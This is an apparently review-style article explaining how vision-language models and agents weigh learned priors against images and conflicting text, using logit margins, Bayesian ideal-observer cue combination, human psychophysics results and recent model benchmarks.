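# When learned priors overrule observed evidence in multimodal and agentic AI systems

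## What it means for an expectation to overrule an observation

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Suppose someone recolours a banana purple in a photograph, gives the picture to such a model and asks what colour the banana is. The model answers "yellow", which is correct for bananas in general but wrong for this picture.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to ten openly available models in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They used 493 counterfactual images, which contradict common knowledge, including one of a blue banana. The colour in the picture prevailed over the usual colour on 58 to 96 percent of the images, depending on the model. The "yellow" answer is therefore less common, though in the weakest model it is not far from an even chance.

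The "yellow" answer is an example of prior override, in which a model gives the answer its prior favours although the observation supports another. A model's prior is how strongly it favours an answer before it receives the observation, and researchers measure it by asking the question with the observation left out. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) describe a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model may report a parrot. They point out that the sentence is equally fluent either way, so a user has no sign that the model did not use the image. A prior favours the wrong answer when something unusual turns up, such as a sign of disease in a medical scan or an odd object in the lane ahead, and they note that this is often when a model that reads scans or helps to drive a car is needed most.

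### From pixels to a word

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these systems into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Several layers of computation then update each list with information from the others, so that the numbers for a patch of banana skin also reflect the stalk and the table around it. The resulting lists are called visual tokens.

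A language model also works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers. The joining mechanism, which can be quite small, converts the visual tokens into lists of the size and kind that the language model uses and places them in the input alongside the question. The same machinery then processes both the patch of skin and the word "banana".

Other designs give the language model separate connections to the visual tokens, or skip the visual encoder and feed in the raw squares. Vankadaru and DuTell compared eleven open models that cover eight such architectures. Each model gave the expected answer in between 18 and 36 percent of the conflicts, so the problem does not come from one particular way of connecting images to a language model.

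The output is text, which the model produces one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z stands for a logit, then

p(purple) = exp(z_purple) / (sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two candidate answers:

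ln [ p(purple) / p(yellow) ] = z_purple − z_yellow

The left side is the log-odds of the two answers, and the right side is the difference between their logits, which Vankadaru and DuTell call the margin. They subtract the logit of the answer that the prior supports from the logit of the answer that the image supports. A positive margin therefore means that the model prefers the image's answer, and a negative margin means that it prefers the prior's.

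In a hypothetical example, a model given no image assigns "yellow" a logit of 12 and "purple" a logit of 6. The log-odds of purple over yellow are −6, which makes yellow about 400 times as probable. When the model is shown the purple banana, the logit for "purple" rises to 11 and the logit for "yellow" stays at 12. The log-odds are now −1, and yellow is only 2.7 times as probable. The image has changed the odds by a factor of nearly 150, but a model that picks its most probable token still answers "yellow". The change in the margin shows that the image had a large effect on the model, though not large enough to overturn the prior, so it would be wrong to say the model ignored the image.

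The same measurement shows that a prior is specific to a model and cannot be inferred from common sense. In one test, Vankadaru and DuTell started with 500 images of odd scenes and counted an image as a conflict only if the model being tested chose the expected answer without the image. Between 391 and 425 images qualified, depending on the model, and for the rest the model had no expectation for the image to contradict.

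### Where the expectations come from

A language model learns by predicting text. Training adjusts its parameters so that, across a very large collection of documents, the token that comes next receives a higher probability. In a sentence about the colour of a ripe banana, the model predicts better if it gives "yellow" a much higher probability than "purple". Many other regularities about what things look like, how big they are and where they are found also improve prediction, so the model learns them without anyone writing them in.

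Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied how much of this knowledge carries over to pictures. They trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters on text alone, then attached a visual encoder and trained the combined system to answer questions about images. In one set of experiments, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of text each and varied only the source of the text, comparing sixteen sources. On tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as counting and judging spatial layout, the models did best when trained on either text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or text that describes the visible world, such as writing on food and the arts.

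Han and colleagues use "prior" more broadly than the definition above, which covers only a measurable preference between two answers. They mean any knowledge or ability learned from text that makes visual tasks easier. Their result still matters for the narrower sense because it suggests that both kinds of prior come from the same training. If the training that teaches a model to expect yellow bananas also helps it interpret pictures, an engineer could not simply remove the expectation and keep the ability.

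The expectations also tend to survive when a language model is adapted to process images. Training a large language model is expensive, and Vo describes a general trend towards reusing existing models. Developers freeze the model's parameters or change them lightly, and concentrate the new training on the modules that bring in the image. The model therefore largely keeps the associations it had before it could process images, such as what it associates with bananas.

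### Three failures with the same wrong answer

Someone who reads only the word "yellow" cannot tell what went wrong. The colour may never have reached the language model in a usable form, perhaps because the fruit was tiny in the frame or the software shrank the picture before encoding it. This is a failure of perception, if "perceive" means only that the relevant fact can be recovered from the numbers inside the network. Alternatively, the model may have perceived the colour, but its prior for yellow outweighed it. Or the prompt may have contained a sentence, such as a caption about a ripe yellow banana, that outweighed the picture.

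The distinction matters in practice because a better image can correct only a failure of perception. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this on nine models. When they heavily blurred a picture, restoring the one object that contradicted the prior raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points on every model. When the picture was already clear, sharpening that object or raising its contrast produced no such gain on any of them.

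An experimenter can check whether a caption caused a wrong answer by deleting it and asking again. If the model then answers "purple", it could perceive the colour all along and the caption was responsible. A prior can't be tested this way because it is stored in the model's parameters and can't be removed for one question, so researchers look inside the network instead. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an object's colour from the model's internal numbers. A tenth of the way through the network, the probes already scored above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to name the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour, which means the pictured colour was represented about as clearly in both cases.

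A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not whether the rest of the network can use it. These results also don't justify blaming the prior when a model misreads small print or a faint shadow on a scan, because a whole fruit in an obviously wrong colour is about as easy to perceive as anything in a photograph. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) acknowledges that the dominant explanation for errors in vision-language models is still perceptual.

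The same paper, however, reports a gap between perceiving and answering in a setting with no surprising object. When asked questions that could refer to more than one thing in the picture, the models almost always gave a single answer, in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases on one set of photographs. Even when explicitly told to list the visible candidates first, four of the five models settled on one answer in 48.9 to 85.0 percent of cases. No prior about the colour of fruit is involved here, which suggests that prior override is one instance of a wider weakness in how models use what they have perceived to form their answers.

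### What an observation competes with

An observation can conflict with the prior, the caption, or text that the model wrote earlier. All three can make the same word more likely, but they differ in their value as evidence.

A model's memory summarizes many past cases, so it is informative about bananas in general but not about the particular banana in a picture. A sentence in the prompt is a report about that banana, from a person or program that may know more than the photograph shows. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a clear blue sky and a passage that describes the sky as overcast and grey, and declares neither answer correct. A model might answer "gray" because the passage supplies the stronger evidence, or because the model gives text more weight than it deserves.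 The output is the same in both cases, so counting how often a model follows the text cannot by itself establish a bias.

The model's own earlier text matters because many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) planted one false sentence about the picture, such as a wrong colour for a bathroom wall, at the start of that reasoning and let ten models continue. They tested each model only on questions it could answer unaided. On photographs of everyday scenes, the models got back to the right answer 50 percent of the time, although the image was available throughout. With a harmless sentence in the same place, 94 percent of answers were correct. When the researchers moved the false sentence from the reasoning to the user's message, some models followed it more and others less. A model's tendency to defer to the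 user is evidently separate from its tendency to defer to its own earlier text, so measuring one is a poor guide to the other.

There is also a reason in principle to treat the model's own text as the weakest of the three. If a model writes "the wall is blue" while it can see the picture, that sentence can only have come from the picture. Treating the sentence as further support counts the picture twice, and if the sentence is wrong, it counts a mistake as evidence against the picture. But in a long task, an early note may be the only surviving record of what a screen showed, and then the model has good reason to rely on it.

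### When an action follows

Agents carry out long tasks of that sort. An agent is a model that acts in steps and, after each action, receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a tool's output. It might book a train ticket by clicking through a website, or repair a program by editing files and reading the error messages.

A person who gets the answer "yellow" can check the picture and discard the answer, but an agent acts on it. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate graphical interfaces. They noted that before any click, the agent must determine the interface's state, such as whether a switch is on. These agents often receive both a screenshot and a software-generated text description of the same page, and the two can disagree. When they do, the conflict is between the image and text in the prompt.

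In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave three open models simple browser tasks of up to six clicks and falsified the text description at the first step only. Every later observation was accurate, so the agents could have noticed the error. On tasks that needed only one correct click, they recovered in 41 to 63 percent of cases. On tasks that needed two or more, agents that followed the false text at the first step failed 97 to 100 percent of the time. The wrong click had changed the page, and the agents did not recover even though they saw accurate screenshots of the wrong page. These were short, scripted exercises with fairly small models, and an agent that can undo its steps might do better. Still, the results show that a conflict that would give a chatbot's answer one wrong word can make an agent fail the whole task.

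### When the expectation ought to win

A model is sometimes right to rely on something other than the image. Zhang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the text description was accurate and they blurred the relevant part of the screen until it was illegible. The models they tested did no better than chance from the picture alone, but were right at least 95 percent of the time when given the accurate text.

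Whether an observation should overrule an expectation also depends on the question. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked about the colour of either "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries. For "this" strawberry, the answer should come from the picture, and the models were right more than 80 percent of the time. For "most" strawberries, the picture is irrelevant and the expectation should stand, but the picture overruled it often enough to lower accuracy on colour from 84 percent or more with an ordinary photograph to below 48 percent.

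In the invented example from earlier, the model began with odds of about 400 to 1 for yellow, and the picture moved them by a factor of nearly 150 towards purple. Given these figures, "yellow" is still the better bet. Whether that answer is good judgement or an error depends on how far a picture of that quality should move the odds. A factor of 150 may be right if the photograph is dim or violet stage lights are shining on the fruit. A sharp photograph taken in daylight should count for far more, so answering "yellow" would be an error. The usual standard is the ideal observer, a calculation that combines prior and evidence by Bayes' rule. Psychologists used it to judge human perception long before anyone applied it to these models.

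## How an ideal observer combines expectation and evidence

Once an ideal observer has combined its prior with the evidence, it gives the answer with the smallest expected loss. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, argue that the calculation is useful even where people perform worse than the ideal observer, because before calling an answer wrong, a researcher has to state exactly what the task is, what information it supplies and how that information relates to the world. The calculation differs between estimating a quantity, such as the reading on a dial, and choosing between answers, such as "purple" and "yellow".

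### Estimating a quantity

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a fuel gauge and a written note about the same tank, and has to estimate how full the tank is on a scale from 0 to 1. Psychologists call such sources of information cues. The photograph gives a reading x₁ and the note a reading x₂. Both are right on average, but they have random errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of the other. The model can take a weighted average, with a weight w on the photograph:

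estimate = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Because the errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which means 2wσ₁² = 2(1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue's weight is therefore proportional to its reliability, defined as one over its variance. Substituting this w into the variance formula shows that the reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the two cues' reliabilities, so a second independent cue always makes the estimate more reliable, if only slightly.

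Suppose the photograph gives a value of 0.60 with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.05, and the note gives 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The reliabilities are 1/0.05² = 400 and 1/0.10² = 100, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62. Its reliability is 400 + 100 = 500, so its standard deviation is about 0.045. The note has twice the photograph's standard deviation and a quarter of its weight, but including it still makes the estimate more precise than the photograph alone.

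An expectation enters the average as one more cue. As Landy and colleagues show, if the errors and the prior all follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the same formula, with the prior's mean as an extra reading and one over its variance as the reliability. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fit this formula to language models that estimate lengths and positions. In the gauge example, the note could be replaced by a prior that tanks at this depot are half full on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The weights are again 0.8 for the photograph and 0.2 for the other cue, now the prior, and the estimate is 0.58. If fog then raises the photograph's standard deviation to 0.20, its reliability drops to 25. Its weight falls to 0.2, the prior's rises to 0.8, and the estimate moves to 0.52.

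This pull towards the usual value reduces error on average, but even a correct prior makes some unusual cases worse. Over all the tanks at the depot, using the prior with the foggy photograph cuts the typical error from 0.20 to about 0.09. But for a tank that is 0.80 full, the same rule gives 0.56 on average. That is an error of 0.24, larger than the typical 0.20 from the foggy photograph alone.

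### Choosing between two answers

For the colour of a banana, Bayes' rule reads

P(purple | image) = P(image | purple) × P(purple) / P(image)

where the vertical bar means "given". The same formula holds for yellow. Dividing one by the other removes P(image), and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln [ P(purple | image) / P(yellow | image) ] = ln [ P(image | purple) / P(image | yellow) ] + ln [ P(purple) / P(yellow) ]

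or, in words,

posterior log-odds = evidence + prior log-odds

The posterior log-odds are the log-odds after seeing the image. The evidence is the log Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable this image would be if the banana were purple than if it were yellow. Positive values favour purple.

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for yellow, so the prior log-odds of purple are −6.9. A clear image of a purple banana might add +9. The posterior log-odds are then +2.1, which makes purple 89 percent probable, and the ideal observer answers "purple". If the image is badly blurred and adds only +4, the posterior log-odds are −2.9, which makes purple 5 percent probable, and the ideal observer answers "yellow". That answer is wrong for this banana but still rational, because about 95 of every 100 blurred images with this prior and this evidence would show a yellow banana.

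The best answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general formula, in which an answer needs less sensory evidence if it is more probable or earns a higher reward, and the two effects add. If the 5 percent were the chance of a tumour on a scan, an ideal observer would still raise the alarm if missing a tumour were more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

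The evidence term in this rule already accounts for reliability, which is why blurring the image reduced the evidence from +9 to +4. The rule therefore doesn't need the separate reliability weights used in the averaging rule. In the fuel gauge example, if the only possible levels are 0.60 and 0.70, the photograph supplies evidence of 0.10² / (2 × 0.05²) = 2 for the lower level, and the note supplies 0.10² / (2 × 0.10²) = 0.5 for the higher one. The ratio is four to one, the same as the ratio of the averaging weights 0.8 and 0.2. An ideal observer adds up the evidence from independent cues, so its integration weight, the factor by which it multiplies each cue's evidence, is one.

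Barua and colleagues use this rule to work out what a model should answer when given both an image and a text. They measure the prior by asking the question with neither, then ask it again with each one alone. Each single-cue answer already includes the prior, so they add the two and subtract the prior once. Omitting the subtraction can reverse the result. Suppose the prior log-odds for purple are −6.9, the clear image supplies evidence of +9, and a caption supplies +3. The log-odds are then +2.1 with the image alone and −3.9 with the caption alone. Their sum, −1.8, favours yellow even though both cues are evidence for purple. Counting the prior once gives 9 + 3 − 6.9 = +5.1, which favours purple.

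### How closely people follow the rule

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the averaging rule on four people who judged the height of a bar by sight, by touch or by both. The bar was virtual, so the experimenters could set its seen and felt heights separately. Observers saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and gripped it with devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb.

The experimenters first measured each sense alone by asking observers which of two bars was taller. The threshold, or smallest difference observers could reliably detect, was about 8.5 percent of the bar's 55-millimetre height by touch. By sight it was about 4 percent, rising to 20 percent as the experimenters scattered the dots in depth. The squares of these thresholds are proportional to the variances, so the rule predicts a weight on vision of roughly 0.82 with clean dots and 0.15 with the noisiest.

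Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights of a bar differ by up to 6 millimetres and found which bar with matching heights seemed equally tall. None of the observers noticed the conflicts. The weights inferred from their judgements were close to the predicted ones, and people were more precise with both senses than with either alone. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so observers must have set the weights within the one second that each bar was present.

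The same rule explains ventriloquism, in which a voice seems to come from a puppet's mouth. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) presented clicks and blobs of light at slightly different positions and varied the size of the blobs. People located the smallest blobs to within about 1 degree, the clicks to within about 6, and the largest blobs to within about 20. They placed the combined event at the blob's position when the blob was small, at the click's position when the blob was largest, and near the average of the two for sizes in between. Vision therefore captured sound only when the blobs were small, although many researchers had assumed that it always does.

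Improved precision is evidence that people combine the two senses, because only combining them reduces the error. Average position isn't enough, since someone who used sight on some trials and hearing on the others would produce the same average. Alais and Burr tested precision in six people, using blobs about as hard to locate as the clicks. With both cues, precision was better than the single-cue average by a factor of 1.425, close to the 1.414 the rule predicts. The conditions were artificial, however. The blobs had to spread over about 60 degrees before sound had more influence than sight, and the clicks carried only one of the usual cues to direction, which made hearing about six times less accurate than normal.

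Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, found that people relied on vision more than an ideal observer would. Ten people judged the position of an event whose sound came from 3 degrees to the right of its visual position, at five levels of visual noise. The weight they gave vision started at about 0.8 and fell as the noise increased, as the rule requires, but at every level it was higher than justified by each person's errors with vision or hearing alone. Battaglia and colleagues could reproduce the weights by assuming that people overestimate how precise their vision is. But they chose the size of that overestimate to fit the same data, so the good fit is weak support for the explanation.

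Alais and Burr suggest several reasons for the different results. In the earlier experiment the sound was always on the same side of the visual target, so people may have gradually recalibrated one sense against the other. Alais and Burr had also trained their observers on the sounds and told them to imagine a ball hitting the screen, which may have encouraged them to trust their hearing. In both experiments people shifted weight towards the more reliable cue, but the results differ on whether they shifted it far enough. Vision-language models also shift in the right direction, although Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured only 11 to 82 percent of the ideal observer's response to changes in reliability.

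### When averaging is the wrong response

The averaging rule assumes that both cues concern the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. Combining the two cues improves the hunter's aim if a bird caused both, but worsens it if the wind moved the branch. A photograph and a caption raise the same problem, since the caption may belong to a different picture.

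The size of the disagreement is evidence about whether the two cues describe the same tank. If the gauge in the photograph still reads 0.60 but the note now puts the level at 0.25, a weighted average would be 0.53, a value that neither cue supports. An ideal observer instead compares two hypotheses, that the cues describe one tank or that they describe two. If they describe one tank, the difference between the readings should have a standard deviation of about 0.11 (the square root of 0.05² + 0.10²), so a gap of 0.35 would be very unusual. If they describe two tanks, each equally likely to be at any level, a gap of that size would not be unusual. Starting from even odds, the probability of one tank is about 3 percent. With the original note of 0.70, it would be about 71 percent.

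The observer then averages the two estimates, weighted by those probabilities. With the note at 0.70, the best estimate for the photographed tank is 0.71 × 0.62 + 0.29 × 0.60, or about 0.61. With the note at 0.25, it is almost exactly 0.60, so the note has practically no influence. As one cue moves further from the other, its effect on the estimate first grows and then shrinks toward zero, a pattern that fixed weights cannot reproduce.

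*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) showed that people behave in much this way. Nineteen people saw a brief flash and heard a brief noise, each at one of five positions up to 10 degrees either side of centre, and reported where each was. The further apart the two were, the less the flash shifted the reported position of the sound. A causal inference model with four adjustable parameters explained 97 percent of the variance in the responses, while a model that always fused the two cues explained 56 percent. When fitted to half the data, the causal model predicted the other half almost as well.

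In the fitted model, the prior probability that a flash and a noise shared a source was 0.28. People therefore relied on vision to locate sounds much less than they would have under full averaging, even though their vision was about four times as precise as their hearing. Someone who assumed a common source would have mistaken this for a bias against vision. Earlier experiments had mostly avoided the issue because, as Knill observes, the conflicts they used between cues were about as small as those sensory noise produces, and a simple weighted average is a good approximation for conflicts of that size.

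An ideal observer can set aside a prior in the same way. Landy and colleagues describe a person judging the slant of an oval shape. Most ovals in a picture are circles seen at an angle, so the oval's proportions indicate its slant. In their illustration, 90 percent of the shapes are circles and the rest are ellipses of random proportions. If the difference between the two eyes' views suggests a slightly different slant, the ideal observer averages the two estimates. If it suggests a very different slant, the shape is probably not a circle, and the observer almost entirely abandons the assumption that it is. The observer can do this because the prior allows a 10 percent chance of other shapes. The bell-shaped prior for the fuel tanks has no such allowance, so it keeps pulling the estimate however extreme the reading is.

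### Ways to depart from the ideal

A model can give the wrong answer about the purple banana because its prior is wrong. If the true odds are 1,000 to 1 against purple but the model's prior log-odds are −12 instead of −6.9, the clear image raises them only to −3, and the model answers "yellow" with 95 percent confidence. A model that learned from text could easily have such a prior, because how often people write that something is yellow is a poor guide to how often it is yellow.

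A model with a correct prior can still misjudge how reliable its evidence is. For example, it may treat a sharp image as blurred and draw evidence of +4 from it when +9 was available. The people in the experiment by Battaglia and colleagues seem to have made the opposite mistake by treating noisy vision as precise.

A wrong integration weight shows up only when cues compete. Suppose a model draws the full +9 from the clear image when the image is the only cue, and a caption then adds modest evidence of −1, favouring yellow. With the prior of −6.9, the ideal observer gets 9 − 1 − 6.9 = +1.1, or 75 percent for purple. A model that multiplies the image's evidence by 0.7 whenever text is present gets −1.6, or 17 percent. Barua and colleagues can detect this fault because they measure each cue alone before measuring the combination. In people, the fault is harder to separate from misjudged reliability.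 The results of Battaglia and colleagues would look much the same if people judged the precision of their vision correctly and then gave it extra weight anyway.

A model also miscalculates if it treats dependent cues as independent. Three websites that copied one mistaken caption count as one piece of evidence, worth −1 in this example. Counting it three times takes the posterior log-odds from +1.1 to −0.9, which changes the answer to "yellow". Similarly, for quantities, combining two independent notes that each have a standard deviation of 0.10 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07, but if one note is a copy of the other, it stays at 0.10. Landy and colleagues point out that when normally distributed errors are correlated, the best estimate is still a weighted average, with weights that account for the correlation.

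Finally, an observer can work out the right probabilities and still choose badly. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* tests models of human judgement that include noisy knowledge of the prior, sensory noise, occasional lapses and various rules for turning probabilities into a choice. One rule is probability matching, in which a person who thinks purple is 89 percent probable says "purple" 89 percent of the time. Always saying "purple" would be right 89 percent of the time, while matching is right about 80 percent. A language model that samples words according to their probabilities does the same, so some of its "yellow" answers may come from the sampling and would disappear if it always chose the most probable word.

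### Are tests with only unusual images fair?

Most tests in this field use counterfactual images, in which the expected answer is always wrong. One objection is that these tests penalize a model for having a prior that works well on ordinary images. The table uses the banana figures to check this objection. It compares an observer that always follows the image with an ideal observer whose prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for yellow. Evidence of 4 in either direction corresponds to a blurred image that shows the true colour about 98 percent of the time and the other colour otherwise. Evidence of 9 corresponds to a clear image that shows the wrong colour about once in 8,000 times.

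| Test set | Errors if the observer always follows the image | Errors by the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yellow bananas and 1 purple, blurred | about 18 | 1 |
| 1,000 purple bananas, blurred | about 18 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 purple bananas, clear | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

The objection is correct for blurred images. The observer that makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary bananas gets every purple one wrong, so a benchmark of blurred counterfactual images would rank the two observers in the wrong order. The objection fails for clear images, because the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior and the ideal observer scores almost perfectly. In this example, only prior odds above about 8,000 to 1 would justify answering "yellow" to a clear picture of a purple banana.

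The relevant frequency of purple bananas is how often they appear in the pictures people ask about. This is probably higher than their frequency in shops, since a strange colour is a good reason to take a photograph and ask. Rarity therefore excuses few of the model's errors on a whole fruit in an obviously wrong colour, such as the blue banana that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used. It is a better excuse for errors on small, distant or ambiguous details.

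A fair test should include ordinary images as well as counterfactual ones, and give the model a way to learn how common each kind is. A person who had seen twenty purple bananas in a row would expect another, but a model that receives every question separately cannot adjust. Ma and colleagues address this by drawing their lengths and positions evenly from a known range and including earlier trials in the prompt. They also blur the images by controlled amounts, so the evidence varies while the task stays the same. Landy and colleagues warn that artificial conflicts may be larger than any that occur naturally and may cause observers to combine cues differently. They suggest checking whether the results hold across conflicts of different sizes.

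The test also needs a measure of evidence, and the choice of measure affects what counts as an error. Ernst and Banks based their predictions on how well each person could judge by sight and by touch, so they didn't count poor eyesight as a failure to combine cues. An experimenter can do the same with a model by measuring its evidence from its answers to the image alone. This method isolates faults in combining cues, but it misses cases where the model draws too little from a sharp picture. Catching those requires comparing the model with an observer that can use everything in the picture.

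When an experimenter measures the prior and the evidence separately, an answer counts as a failure to weigh them properly only if the evidence outweighed the prior and the model still gave the answer the prior favored. Barua and colleagues come close to this test, using 2,765 questions and six levels of degradation each for image and text. But they acknowledge that they did not vary the prior independently of the evidence and have not yet applied their method to counterfactual images.

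## How models weigh an image against text that contradicts it

Early studies of this conflict counted how often models followed the image and how often they followed the text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and the brands behind websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two similar descriptions of each picture, one that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. For websites, the text was the page's HTML code. The ten models received the image and the text together, with a warning that the text might contain errors.

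Deng and colleagues looked only at questions that a model answered one way from the image alone and another way from the text alone. Their text preference ratio is the share of cases in which the model, given both, kept the text's answer, out of those in which it kept either answer. They concluded that the models have a "blind faith in text". The table gives the ratio, in percent, for four of the models when the text was wrong.

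| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86 | 88 | 84 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku | 83 | 48 | 77 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 | 49 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 10 | 3 | 29 | 1 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model, fell from 79 to 29 percent accuracy on photographs when the description was wrong. But Claude Sonnet scored 67 percent without a description and 68 percent with a wrong one. All ten models are now about two years old or more, and even at the time the strongest of them mostly followed the image.

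The ratio also rose in one model when the text came before the image. Models tended to follow the text when they were sure of their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only answer, and the image when the reverse was true. Telling a model to focus on the image made little difference. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the ratio was 14.2 percent with that instruction and 16.8 percent with an instruction to focus on the text. Further training had a much larger effect. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 extra examples, some with misleading text, raised its accuracy on photographs with wrong descriptions from 29 to 71 percent, but lowered its accuracy with correct descriptions from 92 to 88 percent.

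Barua and colleagues cite three other groups that reported different preferences. Yan and colleagues (2026) found models that lean towards vision, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that the preference varies with a model's architecture, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) found that it shifts towards images as the text becomes more complex.

These reports don't necessarily contradict each other, because how often a model follows the image over the text depends on both the strength of the evidence and the weight the model gives it. Experimenters can separate the two by degrading the image and the text by known amounts and measuring how the answers change, as psychologists did with sight and touch.

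### Combining two descriptions of the same thing

Ma and colleagues took this approach in BayesBench, a set of estimation tasks for nine models. The models estimated where a marker sat on a line, the ratio between the lengths of two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and how long a transcribed conversation had lasted. The first three tasks came as an image, as text or as both. The text version drew the lines with keyboard characters or described the path in words. The image and text always showed the same quantity, so BayesBench measures how well a model combines two cues and gives only indirect evidence of what it would do if they disagreed.

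One of its measures, the Bayesian consistency score, records whether a model leans more on its prior when it has reason to. The prior here is an expected value that the model can pick up from earlier trials. Ma and colleagues made five changes, each of which should shift weight from the current stimulus to the prior:

- a prompt saying that the data are noisy
- a prompt giving the range of earlier values
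- a constant blur on the images
- a blur that increases from trial to trial
- a longer record of earlier trials

For each change in each of the three tasks, a model gets +1 if its weight on the prior rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It gets 0 if the prior ends up with more than 90 percent of the weight, since the model is then almost ignoring its current input. The total ranges from −15 to 15. The score counts only the direction of each shift, so a model that moves a tenth of the correct distance gets full marks. It also measures only weight on the prior and does not compare text with images.

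GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9, but combined text and images poorly. On the winding path, its error was 0.01 with the text alone and 0.20 with the image alone, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the averaging rule gives the image a weight of about a quarter of one percent. When the model had both cues, its answers shifted with the image more than that weight would predict. Its image-only error was the lowest of the nine models, so the problem was how much it relied on the image, not unusually poor vision. Its accuracy with the text probably came partly from reasoning, which Ma and colleagues could reduce in this model but not turn off.

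Llama-4 Maverick did better with the image and the text together than the best weighted average of its answers from each alone. A weighted average is optimal only under particular assumptions about the errors, so this doesn't mean the model beat an ideal observer. The model may, for instance, use the text to interpret the image, which no average of two finished answers can capture.

### One weight for the image and one for the text

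Barua and colleagues studied actual conflicts using 2,765 questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, each paired with a passage that supported a different answer from the image. For the documents and photographs, they reused misleading passages from Deng and colleagues. They blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to 32 pixels, and replaced the passage's words with random ones at six levels, from none to all. Every question therefore appeared in 36 versions, one for each combination of blur and word replacement.

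Four open models took the test. For each version, the researchers computed the log-odds of the two answers from the probabilities the model gave them, and tried to predict this number from the model's responses to the image alone, the text alone and the bare question. With positive values favouring the image's answer, their equation is

log-odds = w_image × image evidence + w_text × text evidence + prior log-odds

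The text evidence is normally negative because the passage supports the other answer. Both integration weights would be one for an ideal observer. They are fixed for each model and type of picture, while the evidence differs from question to question.

They fitted the weights using only the 11 cells on two edges of the grid, where at most one cue was degraded. They then predicted the answers to new questions in the other 25 cells, where both cues were degraded. The predictions accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the log-odds (R²) for Gemma3 and 80 to 86 percent for the other three models.

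Several other rules did worse or no better. Following only the cue the model is more confident about lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35, and setting both weights to one lowered it by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the effect of each cue depend on the strength of the other added at most 0.001, so these models seem to combine evidence from text and images much as if the two were independent cues. The original weights also predicted almost as well as newly fitted ones when Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring the images and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them.

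The equation explains how a model that gives images more weight can still favour the text's answer. On undamaged inputs, the average evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average evidence from the image, for every model and every type of picture. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images. For Qwen3.5 on real-world scenes, the averages were +1.65 for image evidence, −4.77 for text evidence and +0.10 for the prior. If both weights were one, the log-odds of the image's answer would be −3.0, a probability of about 5 percent. With the model's own weights, 0.71 for the image and 0.48 for the text, the log-odds rise to −1.0, or about 27 percent, so the text's answer is still more likely. On scanned documents, where the same model extracts more evidence from a clear picture, the two answers are almost equally likely.

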